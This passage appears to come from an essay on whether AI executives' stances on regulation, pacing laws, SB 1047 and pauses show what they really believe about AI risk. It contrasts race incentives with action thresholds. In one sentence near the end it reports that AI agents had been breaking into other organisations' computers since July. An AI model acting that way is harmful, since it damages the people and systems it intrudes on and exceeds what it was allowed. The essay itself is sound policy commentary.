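If a company is sincere but trapped in a race, it should want a law that slows all its competitors too. Amodei proposes one that would let regulators block dangerous models and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. As the race explanation predicts, Anthropic accepts a short wait alone while Amodei asks for one four to six times as long for everyone.

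A company's support for a law is weaker evidence of its beliefs about AI risk if the law is unlikely to pass. Suppose a law would cost a company $10 billion but has a 2% chance of passing, whether or not the company supports it. The company can praise the law knowing that it will probably never have to pay. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump had already refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Companies had also endorsed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, but signing a letter costs a company even less than supporting a law.

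A bill close to becoming law is a better test. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety rules on the most powerful models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Altman had been warning about AI for nine years by then. The race alone doesn't easily explain OpenAI's opposition, since the law would have covered its American rivals too. Anthropic's critics cite its push for changes that weakened the bill, while its defenders cite its later letter telling the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

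Rules can also protect the companies that ask for them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that laboratories with many lawyers would write the rules and keep competitors out. He adds that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, so most start-ups would be exempt. But a start-up that caught up with Anthropic would have to obey rules that Anthropic had helped to design. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a rule that slowed every company equally would keep the leading company ahead.

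Two details of his proposal count against that suspicion. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he says companies should be liable for harm they cause carelessly, even if they have obeyed the rules. A company that only wanted protection would normally ask for a single national standard and immunity from lawsuits.

A pause that bound every country would test the race explanation more directly. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first reason depends on a race. The writer Scott Alexander has asked whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everybody, and thezvi wants him to answer. If he would not support one, he is continuing partly because he thinks AI is worth the risk, so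 he can't put all the blame on his rivals.

Other critics would go further. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei could oppose an American ban and still mean what he says about the race with China, because the ban would not bind China.

### Cautious acts by people who play the danger down

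Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September 2026 that the industry did not need to slow down together. He said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, and cited this as a reason to let companies manage the problem themselves. He once said that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid, and a person can believe that and still not want customers to use his product for hacking. The delay therefore does not show that he secretly agrees with Amodei.

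His delay is therefore evidence about his action threshold for ordinary accidents, but we can infer almost nothing from it about his p(doom). We could infer more about his p(doom) if Meta had paid for a precaution that was useful only against extinction.

Trump's conduct looks more contradictory. He rejected a slowdown, but in the same month his administration published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Amodei says recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators. The administration also arranged a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. Beijing had dismissed Amodei's call to slow down as a "Cold War playbook".

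Someone could reject the slowdown and still want the hotline because the two have different action thresholds. Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A hotline costs $100 million and removes one-thousandth of the risk, so it is worth having if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. Slowing the whole industry costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk, so it is worth doing only if the probability is above 10%. An official whose credence was between 0.1% and 10% would install the hotline and refuse the slowdown, and he could honestly say that he did not expect a disaster.

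Politics would explain the same choices. AI agents had been breaking into other organisations' computers since July, and a president can respond to public alarm with a voluntary agreement that requires very little of him, whether or not he thinks there is any danger. Both explanations predict easy precautions, but they make different predictions about whether he would pay for an expensive one that voters would never hear about, such as secret tests of models before companies use them.
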